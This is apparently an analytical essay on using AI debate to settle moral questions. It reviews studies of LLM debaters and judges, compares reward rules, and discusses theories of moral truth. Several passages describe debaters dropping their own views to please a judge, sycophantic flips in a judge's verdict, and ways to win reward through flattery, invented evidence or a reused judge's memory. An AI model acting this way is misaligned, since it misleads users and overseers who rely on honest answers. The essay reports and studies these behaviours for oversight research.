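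The debaters were OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The researchers asked each model every question five times and took its most common answer as its prior view. They then reworded the questions and dropped any on which a model changed its answer, which left 145. For each question, they described a judge who would probably disagree with the model. For example, a model that put duty above retribution got a vindictive judge inclined to vigilante justice.

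Next, they told each model that its goal was to convince this judge and asked which side it wanted to defend. All four models often abandoned their prior view for the side the judge seemed to favour. The models rarely changed sides when they chose without a description of the judge. The two OpenAI models switched more often when they expected an opponent, and the other two switched more often when they expected to argue alone.

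Carro and colleagues hadn't trained the models on verdicts, but telling them to win was enough to make them drop a view they had held through repeated and reworded questions. A verdict reward would strengthen this habit if switching sides won debates, but the experiment can't show whether it did. Debaters who switched were trying to please the judge described to them, while the actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, never saw that description and was told to stay analytical and objective.

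The models were more persuasive when they defended their own prior view, although another AI model tended to rate their arguments for the opposite view more highly. Carro and colleagues say the result supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. On questions without known answers, they count a debater as lying when it defends something it doesn't believe.

A simpler explanation is that a debater defending its own view was usually also defending the judge's. Most commercial chatbots would give the same answer to many of the dilemmas, such as whether a personal trainer should claim certifications they don't have, so the judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, probably shared many of the debaters' views. That would have given a debater defending its own view an advantage whether or not it believed what it said.

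The judge's consistency fits this explanation. Carro and colleagues had the judge rule on each question many times, with different debaters on each side, and measured how often it chose its more frequent answer. A judge that flipped a coin would also score above 50%, because one answer usually comes up more often by chance. The last column gives this coin-flip score.

| | Verdicts per question | Share for the more frequent answer | Expected from coin flips |
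|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 8 | 77.7% | 64% |
| Debate, taking turns | 12 | 85.9% | 61% |
| Debate, speaking simultaneously | 24 | 84.5% | 58% |

The consultants defended each side equally often, so a judge who always believed the consultant would have split its verdicts evenly. The actual judge usually chose the same answer, whoever argued for it. Its views weren't completely fixed, because when the models took turns in a debate, it favoured the second speaker in all but one pairing of models.

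Carro and colleagues suggest that the judge's prior beliefs played a substantial role. But they didn't ask the judge for its opinion before the debates, and a judge with no prior would also consistently favour one side if that side had better arguments. On a factual question, researchers could separate these explanations by checking whether the favoured side was correct. On moral questions, they would at least need the judge's answers from before the debate.

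If Carro and colleagues had trained the debaters on these verdicts, the debaters would probably have learned to ignore the description and defend whatever Claude 3.5 Haiku tends to accept. That would look like a return to principle, because the judge's views were probably similar to the debaters' own. If the judge's views had been different, the same reward would have pulled the debaters away from their prior views.

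### Would paying for a change of mind help?

If the final verdict favours the side the judge started on, a natural remedy is to reward debaters for how far they shift the judge's view towards their side. Oxford-style debates do this with human audiences, who vote on the motion before and after the debate. The side that gains the most support wins, even if most of the audience still disagrees with it.

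The same idea works with a single judge who reports their confidence before and after the debate. Suppose the judge's confidence in side A rises from 30% to 45%, so their confidence in side B falls from 70% to 55%.

| Form of reward | Debater for A | Debater for B |
|---|---|---|
| Win or loss | 0 | 1 |
| Final confidence | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Change in confidence | +0.15 | −0.15 |

Under the win-or-loss rule, A gets no reward for its progress, because the judge still leans towards B. The other two rules reward progress, and whether they differ in practice depends on who chooses the sides.

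When debaters are assigned sides, rewarding the judge's final confidence gives them the same incentive as rewarding the change in confidence. If the judge reports 30% confidence in debater A's side before the debate, A's change-based reward is the judge's final confidence minus 0.30, and nothing A says can alter the 0.30. If one speech would bring the judge to 45% and another to 40%, the first earns A 0.05 more under either rule.

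Training methods that compare each reward with a group average cancel out the judge's starting confidence. Suppose the judge starts at 30%, and A writes three versions of a speech that leave the judge at 45%, 40% and 35%. Rewarding final confidence gives 0.45, 0.40 and 0.35, with an average of 0.40. Rewarding the change in confidence gives 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, with an average of 0.10. In both cases the first version is 0.05 above average and the last is 0.05 below, so the model learns the same thing. If flattery or invented evidence raises the judge's final confidence, rewarding the change reinforces it as much as rewarding final confidence does.

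When debaters choose their sides, the judge's initial confidence differs between the options, so rewarding final confidence and rewarding the change in confidence can favour different answers. Suppose a debater can foresee that the judge will move from 30% to 45% for A, whoever argues for it. Under the final-confidence rule, the reward is 0.45 for defending A and 0.55 for defending B, so the debater picks B, the side the judge already favours. Under the change-based rule, defending A gains 0.15 and defending B loses 0.15, so the debater picks A. In the earlier example, where the judge's odds against the truth fall from 16:1 to 2:1, the change-based rule would make the truth the better side to choose even though it loses the verdict.

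Experiments with people suggest that rewarding the change in judges' answers, rather than their final verdict, could alter which side a debater defends. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* found that, among judges with a mistaken general belief, the share choosing the correct answer rose from 20% to 44%. A debater who knew it was facing this group would defend the false answer if it were rewarded for the final verdict, and the correct answer if it were rewarded for the change. In Rahman and colleagues' debates, about 60% of judges moved towards the truth in both the mainstream and the sceptical group.

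Rewarding debaters for changing judges' minds creates a new problem when debaters know what an individual judge thinks. Suppose a debater facing the 92 judges from the earlier table gains one point when a judge switches to its side, loses one when a judge switches away, and gets nothing otherwise.

| Answer the debater always defends | Debates won | Average points for changes |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's first answer | 75% | −0.25 |
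| The correct answer | 58% | +0.16 |
| The opposite of the judge's first answer | 25% | +0.25 |

Debaters rewarded by the final verdict do best by siding with what the judge already believes, while those rewarded for changing the judge's mind do best by always opposing it. Both rules make the correct answer matter less than the judge's initial view. The problem with rewarding change is smaller if increases in confidence count as well as switches, because a debater can then gain by making the judge more confident in their first answer. But the problem remains when the judge is nearly certain. If a judge is 98% sure that torturing animals for fun is wrong, a debater defending that view can gain at most 0.02. If an unfamiliar argument lowers the judge's confidence to 95%, the debater defending torture gains 0.03.

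Measuring the change in log-odds removes this ceiling. A move from 98% to 99% then earns about as much as a move from 50% to 67%, because both roughly double the odds. When arguments add up independently, subtracting the prior also means that debaters are rewarded only for what their arguments contributed. However, this works only if the judge weighs evidence fairly. A judge with belief bias gives less weight to evidence against their prior, and subtracting the prior doesn't undo that.

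Even with a perfectly fair judge, the side with the stronger new evidence isn't always more likely to be right. Suppose a lottery draws the first of its six digits and it matches a certain ticket, raising the ticket's chance of winning from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand. Rewarding debaters for how much they change the judge's belief favours the one who says the ticket will win, although it almost certainly won't. Users receive only the debater's opening answer, so they would get the wrong one.

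Rewarding debaters for how far they move the judge also requires the judge to report its starting belief honestly. In an Oxford-style debate, audience members who support the motion can vote against it at first and for it afterwards, which inflates the swing. An AI judge with no stake in the result has less reason to do this, but reusing a judge causes a different problem. If the judge remembers earlier debates, a debater who chooses its side can move the judge from 30% to 45% in one debate and back to 30% in the next, earning a reward of 0.15 each time. Using a fresh judge for every debate prevents this.

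## Can AI arguments move a moral verdict in either direction?

A judge can fail by ignoring the debaters and always sticking to their prior view, or by siding with whoever argues best. Researchers can test for the second failure even without a known answer, by having two advocates argue a question, then swap sides and argue it again, to see whether the verdict changes.

Suppose a strong advocate and a weak one debate whether eating factory-farmed meat is wrong, then switch sides and debate it again. If the judge says "wrong" both times, the verdict depends on the question or on what the judge already believed. If the strong advocate wins both times, the verdict depends on who argued each side. We can then tell that one of the two verdicts is mistaken without knowing which.

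The strong advocate's win rate over many questions gives a minimum for how often exchanging the advocates changes the verdict. When the same side wins both debates on a question, each advocate wins once. The strong advocate can therefore win more than half of all debates only if it wins from both sides on some questions. If it wins a share *w* of all debates, the verdict changes on at least 2*w* − 1 of the questions. A win rate of 60% means the verdict changes on at least 20% of questions, and a win rate of 90% means at least 80%.

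### Arguing from duties and from consequences

In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI could push people's moral judgments in opposite directions. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to argue from deontology, the view that we have duties that make some acts wrong even if they do more good than harm. They instructed another to argue from utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. Both versions used the same underlying model, so neither side had a more capable one.

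In the first study, 124 people judged 20 moral dilemmas alone. A week later, they discussed each dilemma with one of the two versions, chosen at random, and then judged it again. Two weeks after that, they judged the dilemmas a third time, alone.

Lyu and colleagues used a method called *process dissociation* to measure concern for moral rules separately from concern for consequences. Counting how often people accept a harmful act would mix the two, because someone who refuses to torture a suspect to prevent a bombing may care a lot about the rule against torture or only a little about the lives at stake. In ten of the dilemmas, the harmful act does more good than harm, so someone following the rule would reject it and someone weighing consequences would accept it. In the other ten, a similar act achieves too little to justify the harm, so both would reject it.

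The method assumes that a person decides by consequences with probability U. Otherwise, they reject the act because it is harmful with probability D. This gives two equations:

share of worthwhile harms rejected = (1 − U) × D

share of pointless harms rejected = U + (1 − U) × D

U is the share of pointless harms a person rejects minus the share of worthwhile harms they reject. D is the share of worthwhile harms they reject divided by 1 − U. For example, a person who rejects six of ten worthwhile harms and eight of ten pointless ones has a U of 0.2 and a D of 0.75. If they later reject three worthwhile harms and nine pointless ones, U rises to 0.6 and D stays at 0.75. They now accept more harm, but only because they give more weight to consequences.

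The table shows each group's average scores, in standard deviations from the overall average.

| | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to the duty model: duty score | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Talked to the duty model: consequence score | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Talked to the consequence model: duty score | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Talked to the consequence model: consequence score | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

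Each model strengthened the inclination it argued for and had no significant effect on the other. Right after the conversations, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their duty scores and 0.98 in their consequence scores. These are large effects for about two and a half exchanges per dilemma. If the scores follow a bell curve, someone who saw only a person's consequence score could correctly guess that person's model about 69% of the time. Guesses based on scores from before the conversations would have been hardly better than chance.

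Two weeks later, the differences had shrunk to 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues conclude that people had internalised the arguments. People judged the same 20 dilemmas each time, though, so some may have remembered their earlier answers. The researchers also suggest that the shift towards consequences lasts longer, because only the duty score fell significantly between the second and third rounds. But the two declines were similar (0.23 and 0.16), and the researchers didn't test the difference between them.

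The second study tested for effects on topics the models hadn't discussed. 274 Americans judged the dilemmas, either after talking to one of the models or without any conversation. They then rated 11 proposed policies, including abortion rights, gun restrictions, the death penalty and the torture of terrorists. Compared with people who had no conversation, those who talked to the duty model scored 0.77 standard deviations higher on duty and 0.75 lower on consequences. The consequence model raised consequence scores by 0.67 and left duty scores about the same.

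The duty model strengthened people's sense of duty, and this seemed to make them less willing to vote for each of the 11 policies, which came from both left and right. The estimated effects were between about 0.2 and 0.5 points on a seven-point scale. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who worry more about breaking a moral rule prefer to leave things as they are. The consequence model had no detectable effect of this kind on any policy, perhaps because people disagree about what the policies would do.

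These policy results are weaker evidence than the shifts in moral inclination. They come from a mediation analysis, which estimates how much of the model's effect on policy views came through changes in the duty score. That estimate is reliable only if nothing else, such as religion, influences both a person's duty score and their view of abortion. It also doesn't show that people who talked to the duty model ended up less supportive of the policies overall.

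Nobody in either study heard both models, so the experiments resemble consultancy more than debate. If the models had argued in front of the same person, their effects might have cancelled out, or one model might have won. But a reward for persuading people would have gone to both models, even though they taught opposite principles. The result resembles the earlier one on conspiracy theories, where a single AI could raise or lower people's belief by similar amounts.

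### Two sides and a stronger advocate

*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested AI judges on 15 appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland in which at least one human judge had dissented. Four language models acted as advocates and wrote arguments of up to 300 words for both parties in every case. In each trial, an AI judge read the facts and one argument for each party, written by different advocates, and decided who should win. There were 20 AI judges, some of which were the same model using different amounts of reasoning.

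Advocates argued randomly assigned sides, so an advocate's win rate should reflect its arguments rather than the sides it was given. Averaged over all pairings, the stronger advocate won between 58% and 70% of the time, depending on the judge. In each judge's most lopsided pairing, usually GPT-5.1 against the older GPT-4o, the stronger advocate won between 63% and just over 90% of the time. By the calculation above, swapping the advocates in that pairing would change at least 26% of verdicts under the least affected judge and about 80% under the most affected.

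The lowest averages overstate the effect somewhat, because Suttle and Lillis count whichever advocate won more often in each pairing as the stronger one. With about 100 trials per pairing, a judge that ignored the arguments would still seem to favour the stronger advocate about 54% of the time.

The table compares five of the judges. The order test repeated the trials between GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o with the parties and their arguments in reverse order. In the one-sided test, a judge first decided the case from the facts alone, then decided it again after reading a single argument against its first verdict.

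| Judge | Stronger advocate wins, average | Stronger advocate wins, most lopsided pairing | Verdict changes when the order is reversed | Verdict changes after a one-sided argument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (more reasoning) | 60% | 73% | 18% | 11% |
| GPT-5.1 (medium reasoning) | 61% | 72% | 17% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 69% | 90% | 16% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (reasoning) | 70% | 85% | 27% | 82% |
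| GPT-5-nano (minimal reasoning) | 59% | 63% | 58% | 82% |

The last two columns suggest that GPT-5-nano can't tell a strong argument from a weak one, although it appears the hardest of the five to sway in the first two. It accepts almost any argument presented alone, and when it is given two, its verdict depends on their order more than half the time. The stronger advocate also has a low win rate with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.1, but these models seem to have views of their own, because one-sided arguments rarely change their verdicts.

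The best judges may not be unstable when the order changes, although Suttle and Lillis conclude that all the judges are. Without any arguments, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual verdict on a case 92% of the time, so two runs on the same case could disagree up to 15% of the time by chance. Reversing the order changed only 11% of its verdicts. Order probably does matter for Claude Sonnet 4.5, because reversing it changed 18% of verdicts, and two runs would disagree at most 6% of the time by chance.

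Another result favours debate over consultancy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed its verdict in 11% of cases when it read an opposing argument in a new conversation, but in 55% when the argument came as a user's reply to its own first verdict. Suttle and Lillis attribute the difference to sycophancy, and a judge who hears two opposing advocates has no single user to please.

### How open should a judge be?

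Suttle and Lillis want a judge to be "persuadable, but not unduly so," because a hearing is pointless if arguments can't change the judge's mind, but a judge who is too easily moved decides cases by the lawyers' skill. They don't say how persuadable a judge should be, because how much a good lawyer should matter is partly a political question about what people expect from courts. They also didn't test human judges, so their results don't show whether AI judges are more easily swayed than the people they might replace.

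The right amount also depends on why the stronger advocate wins. It may have found a point that the weaker one missed, and a judge should respond to that. To test this, Suttle and Lillis had GPT-4o and GPT-5.1 each argue against a copy of itself, with only one copy given a summary of the arguments from the real case. The better-informed copy won between 51% and 68% of the time in all eight comparisons. Only one of those results was statistically significant on its own, but together they suggest that legal substance has some effect on who wins.

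Two law graduates also judged which argument was more persuasive in each of 180 pairs, where both arguments in a pair were written for the same side of the same case. They agreed on only 100 pairs, compared with about 90 expected by chance. Both graduates ranked GPT-5.1 first, as the AI judges did, but neither ranked GPT-4o last, where the AI judges consistently placed it. The AI judges may have responded to something the graduates didn't value, but the graduates are a poor standard of comparison because they agreed with each other little more often than chance.

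The verdicts depended on the case as well as the advocate. When the advocates had seen only the facts, one party won significantly more often than the other in 7 to 14 of the 15 cases, depending on the judge. A steady preference for one party may reflect the merits of the case or the judge's prior, as it may for the AI judge that gave stable verdicts on moral dilemmas.

When the debaters are copies of one model, neither has a lasting advantage in skill, but what they learn still depends on how easily arguments sway the judge. If arguments never change the judge's verdict, a debater can improve only by picking the side the judge already favors. With an easily swayed judge, small improvements in advocacy bring large rewards on either side of the question, so training produces a debater that can win with whichever answer it opens with.

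### Speaking order and assigned personas

In two other experiments, AI models debated everyday moral conflicts without a separate judge. The debaters gave verdicts themselves and could change them as they talked, so these experiments resemble a jury's discussion more than a trial.

Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, used 1,000 posts from "Am I the Asshole", a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask who was to blame. The researchers picked the posts on which commenters disagreed most. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash debated for up to four rounds, either answering simultaneously or taking turns. The researchers told the models to find the correct verdict and not to change their minds just to reach agreement.

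When the models answered simultaneously, GPT-4.1 changed its first verdict in only 3.1% of its debates with Claude and 0.6% of its debates with Gemini, while the other two models changed theirs in 28% to 41% of debates. The pattern reversed when the models took turns. If Claude spoke first, GPT-4.1 agreed straight away in nearly 90% of cases, although the two had agreed in only 66% when neither could see the other's answer. If GPT-4.1 spoke first, Claude agreed straight away in only about 40%, so reading GPT-4.1's verdict seems to have made Claude more likely to disagree.

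GPT-4.1 therefore seems to resist changing a verdict it has already stated, but to go along with the other models if it hasn't yet given one. Speaking order matters because the models judge differently on their own. Answering independently, GPT-4.1 cleared the person who wrote the post in 79% to 85% of cases, and Claude in about 55%. In one three-way debate with GPT-4.1 first and Claude last, the group cleared the writer in over 70% of cases. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second instead.

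Sachdeva and van Nuenen also told the models to prioritize convincing their opponent, which is closer to what a verdict reward encourages. The models then changed their verdicts less often and reached agreement less often. The experiments ran each debate only once. They also used models without extended reasoning, so newer models may behave differently.

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, found no significant effect of speaking order. But order had less chance to matter in their set-up because each debater had taken a position before the debate began, so neither could adopt the first speaker's view as its starting point. The researchers also checked only whether order changed the debaters' confidence or how often they agreed, so order could still have changed whose view they agreed on.

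The researchers were mainly interested in *personas*, descriptions of people that a model is told to imitate. They created 500 by combining age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality. Pairs of personas that disagreed then debated 131 conflicts between people who knew each other. The researchers chose these conflicts because human readers had split evenly over who was to blame.

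Ideology and personality affected both the initial verdicts and the debates. Libertarian personas reached agreement more often than authoritarian ones. Personas low in openness, agreeableness and extraversion reached agreement less often. When they did, it was more often on their own original view, so their stubbornness was an advantage whether or not that view was right.

A simpler test in the same study shows how much a model's verdict depends on the role it is given. GPT-4o rated blame from 1 (the narrator is to blame) to 5 (the others are). Its average rating was 2.72 as an outside observer, 3.30 when asked to imagine being the narrator, and 1.82 as the narrator's opponent. Llama 4 Maverick's ratings shifted in the same way.

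### Who the judge thinks is speaking

A judge's verdict can also depend on who they believe wrote an argument. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed 230 people short answers to moral and everyday questions, some written by people and others by early language models of the GPT-3.5 family. Participants guessed who wrote each answer and said whether they agreed with the verdict and the reasons.

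The hardest moral questions were about directly harming someone, for example by pushing a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley that would kill five people. On these questions, participants agreed more with answers AI had written, by about half a standard deviation. But they agreed less, by about the same amount, with answers they *believed* AI had written. Both could happen because they guessed the source correctly only 64% of the time with one model and 71% with the other. Across all types of question, they agreed less with answers they attributed to AI.

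This looks like prejudice against AI, as Garcia and colleagues interpret it. But the participants chose the labels themselves, so some may have disliked an answer first and then concluded that a machine wrote it. Randomly labelling the same answers as human or AI would separate the two explanations.

Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026), in *Who Convinced Whom?*, ran a test of that kind with three small open models as the readers and 2,400 questions, a third of them about values and morality. In one experiment, they kept the text of two opinions the same but swapped the labels saying which was the reader's own and which was another model's. If a reader was otherwise equally likely to choose either answer, labelling one opinion as its own would raise the probability of choosing that answer to between 68% and 79%, depending on the model.

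The models also gave more weight to an author described as having a strong record on similar questions than to one with a poor record. The record mattered more than whether the author was a professor or a member of the public. A good record is a sensible reason to trust someone on a factual question, but on a moral question it usually means only that earlier judges agreed with them. The arguments still mattered alongside these labels. Batra and colleagues found that, on questions about values, a message's reasoning accounted for roughly two thirds of its influence and the bare answer for the rest.

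When both debaters are AI and the judge knows it, a general distrust of AI should hurt them equally. It would favour one debater only if that debater sounded more human. Garcia and colleagues tried making AI answers sound more human by shortening them and adding typing errors. Participants then found it harder to spot the AI, but they no longer preferred its answers to the hardest dilemmas. So imitating careless human writing would probably not help a debater win.

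## What would make a moral verdict correct?

In 2018, Irving and colleagues tried a version of debate with people in every role. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog and argue about which it is before a judge who can't see it. Each player may reveal one pixel. Suppose the animal is a cat. The honest player says that the cat's green eye is at the centre of a small rectangle. The liar can't admit that, so he says the green is a blade of grass in front of a dog. The honest player replies that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. They continue until they disagree about a single pixel, which the honest player then reveals. In informal games, the honest player usually won.

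Irving and colleagues remarked that a person could easily trust debate to settle whether a photograph shows a cat or a dog and still doubt it on complex moral questions, where judges may start with wrong moral sentiments and refuse to give them up. This assumes that a moral sentiment can be wrong. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) objects that debate needs a ground truth to validate its answers, which limits its use on contested questions. In the cat or dog case, the photograph is the ground truth. What could serve as ground truth for a moral question depends on which part of the question is in dispute and on what, if anything, makes moral claims true.

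### Taking the meat question apart

Much of the argument about whether eating factory-farmed meat is wrong isn't about morality. Here is one case for "wrong":

1. Animals on factory farms suffer a great deal.
2. When someone buys less meat, farms raise fewer animals on average.
3. The animals' suffering matters enough to outweigh what people gain from eating them.
4. It is wrong to cause harm that outweighs its benefits if one can easily avoid it.

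The first two premises are factual, and an opponent can expose mistakes about them. Suppose the debater for "not wrong" says that one shopper makes no difference because shops order chickens by the crate. The other debater can accept that shops order this way and still argue that each purchase matters on average. If a crate holds 25 chickens and the shop orders another after every 25 sales, each purchase has a 1 in 25 chance of triggering an order for 25 chickens, which adds one chicken on average. The first debater might answer that farms ignore such small changes in demand, and the judge could look at evidence on how farms respond to falling sales. As in the cat game, the dispute gets closer to something the judge can check.

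Logic can also expose a mistake. Suppose the judge believes all of the following:

- It would be wrong to raise dogs for meat in factory-farm conditions.
- It is fine to raise pigs that way.
- There is no morally important difference between dogs and pigs.

Suppose a judge believes that farming pigs is acceptable, that farming dogs is wrong, and that there is no morally relevant difference between the two. These beliefs can't all be true, and a debater only has to point that out. But the judge can restore consistency by giving up any one of them. They might condemn pig farming, accept dog farming, or decide that the long companionship between dogs and people is a morally relevant difference. The debate has shown that at least one of the judge's beliefs is false, but it hasn't shown which one.

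Consistency can still provide a partial ground truth when people agree that some detail shouldn't matter. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* describes an experiment in which researchers answered real job advertisements with about 5,000 CVs, giving some applicants White-sounding names and others African American-sounding names. Employers responded at different rates to otherwise identical CVs. Nobody knows which applicants deserved a call, but most people agree that the name shouldn't matter. Researchers could test whether a few steps of debate make judges' decisions depend less on names. A similar test for the meat question would need agreement that an animal's species shouldn't matter, which is a large part of what the debaters disagree about.

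The third and fourth premises are moral. To see how they interact with the facts, suppose a judge decides by weighing consequences. Let *s* be the extra animal suffering that one meal causes on average, *b* the benefit to the person eating it, and *w* the weight of an animal's suffering compared with equal suffering in a human. This judge will call the meal wrong if

s × w > b

If *s* is 20 and *b* is 1, the meal is wrong when *w* is above 0.05. A judge who sets *w* at 0.1 will say "wrong", and one who sets it at 0.01 will say "not wrong", although they agree about every fact. If a debater then produces good evidence that *s* is 200, the threshold falls to 0.005 and both judges will say "wrong". So evidence alone can properly change a moral verdict, except when the judge sets *w* at zero.

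A debater who wants to raise *w* has to argue by comparison. They might ask whether the same pain would matter in a dog, or in a newborn baby who can't reason any better than a pig. This works only if the judge already cares about the dog or the baby and accepts that the pig is similar in the relevant ways. After enough comparisons, the judge has to decide whether a pig's pain seems to matter that much, and no checkable fact, like a pixel in an image, can settle it. Some judges would also reject the formula, perhaps because they think that killing animals for food is wrong however great the benefit, or that people aren't responsible for what farms do.

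Irving and colleagues foresaw part of this difficulty. When a judgment combines many considerations, one debater can summarise them and the other can attack any part of the summary. They expected this to work perfectly if the considerations combine by a simple operation such as addition, but weren't sure it would work otherwise. If a judge can't say how suffering, pleasure, tradition and farmers' livelihoods combine, an opponent can't show where a debater combined them incorrectly.

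The debaters may not know the answer either. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* lists two conditions for a useful debate experiment: the debaters know more than the judge, and the judge can check at least some facts. Debating how a coin landed, for example, would be useless if the judge could never look at the coin. With *w*, it is as if the debaters haven't seen the coin either. Carro and colleagues point out that the ground truth on subjective questions is unavailable to everyone involved. A highly capable debater may know far more than the judge about pigs' brains and the meat trade without knowing any better how much a pig's pain matters.

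Philosophers disagree about how often moral disputes end like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Realism* (2005) describes two positions among those who believe in moral facts. Some think people mostly share their fundamental principles and disagree about nonmoral facts. Others think some moral disagreements are fundamental. If people mostly share their principles, debate could resolve many moral questions by correcting factual mistakes, and the contrast with cat versus dog would be much smaller than it looks.

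### What a verdict would measure

Philosophers also disagree about what makes a moral claim true. The answer affects whether a persuasive argument for a moral conclusion can be wrong.

| View of moral truth | What the verdict measures | How a winning answer can be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Independent of anyone's attitudes | The judge's estimate of a fact | It is false, even if everyone accepts it |
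| Fixed by a person's own values | The judge's reading of their own values | The judge's other values count against it |
| Relative to a group | One person's reading of the group's standards | The group's standards imply something else |
| No truths, only attitudes | The judge's attitude | It can't be false, but may rest on false beliefs |
| No truths, only mistaken beliefs | The judge's mistaken belief | Any claim that an act is wrong is untrue |

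The view in the first row is a strong form of *moral realism*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Anti-Realism* entry uses a diamond to explain what it means for a fact to be independent of attitudes. The diamond is made of carbon, and would be even if everybody believed otherwise. It is also worth $1,000, but it would be worth more if everybody thought it was. Realists think the wrongness of an act is like the diamond's composition. If they are right, every judge in the world could accept a false answer about the morality of eating meat, and a debater who won with that answer would be persuasive but wrong.

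For a realist, a verdict is useful only if judges' moral beliefs depend on moral facts. In the cat game, the verdict depends on the animal, because a dog would have produced different pixels and made the other answer easier to defend. Critics of realism argue that moral beliefs don't depend on moral facts, and that people with the same upbringing and culture would believe the same things about pigs whatever the moral facts were. Evolution could also have favoured moral beliefs that helped people cooperate, whether or not they were true.

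Realists reply that moral facts do help explain what happens. For example, people are more willing to cooperate with someone because that person is kind. Realists also argue that evolution gave people minds capable of abstract mathematics, so it could have given them minds capable of moral knowledge. They add that anyone who considers their own moral views justified, and thinks justified beliefs must respond to the truth, already assumes that some moral beliefs respond to the truth. But if the critics are right, a verdict reward on moral questions trains debaters on a signal unconnected to moral truth, even if moral truth exists.

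Moral realism also doesn't provide a list of correct verdicts. *The Specification Trap* (2025) observes that if objective moral facts exist, giving an AI system the right values becomes a problem of estimation, but realists disagree radically about what the facts are. A designer who checked verdicts against one realist's theory would mostly be testing whether the judge agreed with that realist.

On other views, moral truths exist but depend on people, like the price of the diamond. *Subjectivism* ties them to the individual. In its simplest form, an act is wrong for a judge if that judge disapproves of it. Persuading a judge to disapprove of eating meat would then make it wrong for that judge, so a debater could hardly be persuasive but wrong. A more demanding form says that a moral judgment is true for someone if it holds up against everything else they value, which leaves room for mistakes.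 Suppose a judge cares deeply about animals' pain, and a debater convinces them that pigs feel none. The judge accepts that eating pigs is not wrong, although their own values, applied to the facts, condemn it.

*Relativism* holds that moral truth is relative to a group. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Relativism* (2004) entry gives the example that "polygamy is morally wrong" may be true relative to one society and false relative to another. A judge's verdict is then rather like a survey of one person. It can be wrong because the judge holds unusual views or misunderstands what their society's standards imply.

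Relativism makes moral verdicts easier to check than realism does, because researchers can ask members of the group whose norms determine the correct answer. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives the example of a game in which one player hands money to another, who decides how much to give back. In some communities, the correct amount may be at least half. Researchers could find this out by asking earlier players how much the recipient *should* return, rather than how much most recipients *do* return.

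But a relativist still has to say which group's standards count. *Appraiser relativism* uses the standards of the person making the judgment, and *agent relativism* uses those of the person being judged. Suppose a judge from a vegetarian community is asked whether it is wrong for a farmer to eat meat, and the farmer's community approves of it. The judge should say "wrong" under appraiser relativism and "not wrong" under agent relativism. Telling the judge to pick the side they believe doesn't tell them which standards to use.

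The last two rows of the table are for philosophers who deny that there are any moral truths. *Noncognitivists* think that people who make moral judgments aren't trying to say something true. For the philosopher A. J. Ayer, saying that stealing money is wrong was like saying "Stealing money!!" in a tone of disapproval. *Error theorists* think that people who make moral judgments are trying to say something true but always fail, because nothing in the world could make a moral judgment true. They see moral claims roughly as atheists see the claim that God loves us. On this view, a debater who persuades a judge that eating meat is wrong, or even that murder is wrong, has won with an untrue answer.

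One standard for a correct moral verdict is what the judge would think after full reflection, with all the relevant knowledge, no biases and unlimited time. This standard appeals to people with quite different views of moral truth.

Choosing one of these views doesn't solve the problem of biased judges. *Meta-ethics and AI* (2026) warns that an AI moral adviser built on realism may mistake people's biases for moral facts, while one built on anti-realism may preserve the same biases by treating them as attitudes.

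Designers can object to some bad verdicts without first settling what makes a moral verdict correct. If a debater wins by inventing evidence that pigs feel no pain, a realist can say that the judge has lost a reason for reaching the true answer. A subjectivist can say that the debater has kept the judge from applying their own values, and a noncognitivist can say that the judge's attitude depends on a false belief. The three views diverge when the judge is consistent and has the facts right, and only *w* remains in dispute.

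### Who else could decide?

The best argument for relying on the verdict is that people have authority over their own values. In the holiday debate, the traveller is the best person to say whether they would rather be too hot or too cold. If an outside expert overruled them and marked Alaska as the correct answer, the expert would be mistaken. If *w* is like a taste for heat, the judge's verdict determines which answer is right, so it can't be a mistaken estimate of the right answer.

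*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that some formal analyses of debate write a task as a computation that occasionally requests a human judgment, and treat those judgments as defining what is correct. This is a convenient idealisation when the debate is about prime numbers, since a tired person can misjudge a number, but it may be literally true when the debate is about what someone values.

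Without the judge's verdict as the reward, somebody would have to write an answer key for moral questions, and the debaters would learn that person's moral views. Choosing wiser judges doesn't avoid this problem, because somebody has to decide who counts as wise. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* distinguishes actions that people consider good from actions that are good in an objective sense, and says that, whatever one's philosophy, the objective sense is "not yet available as a target for AI training."

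*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes three roles for the people whose ratings train a model: they can extend the designers' judgment to more cases, provide evidence about some fact, or hold authority to decide. Developers may feel responsible for acting on their own moral views, but the paper makes the political argument that seeking binding input from the community would be more responsible, because the decisions affect its members. Debate could make that input better informed. The debaters would correct people's factual mistakes and inconsistencies, and people would make the final decision about what matters.

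This argument is strong for questions like the holiday, where the judge also lives with the result, but weaker for the meat question, where the animals live with the result and have no say. Being the authority on one's own values doesn't obviously make someone the authority on what they owe to others. A slave owner might hear both sides and sincerely conclude that slavery is fine. He could be accurate about his own values, but most people would still say he was wrong about slavery. A subjectivist can condemn him too, though only by the subjectivist's own values.

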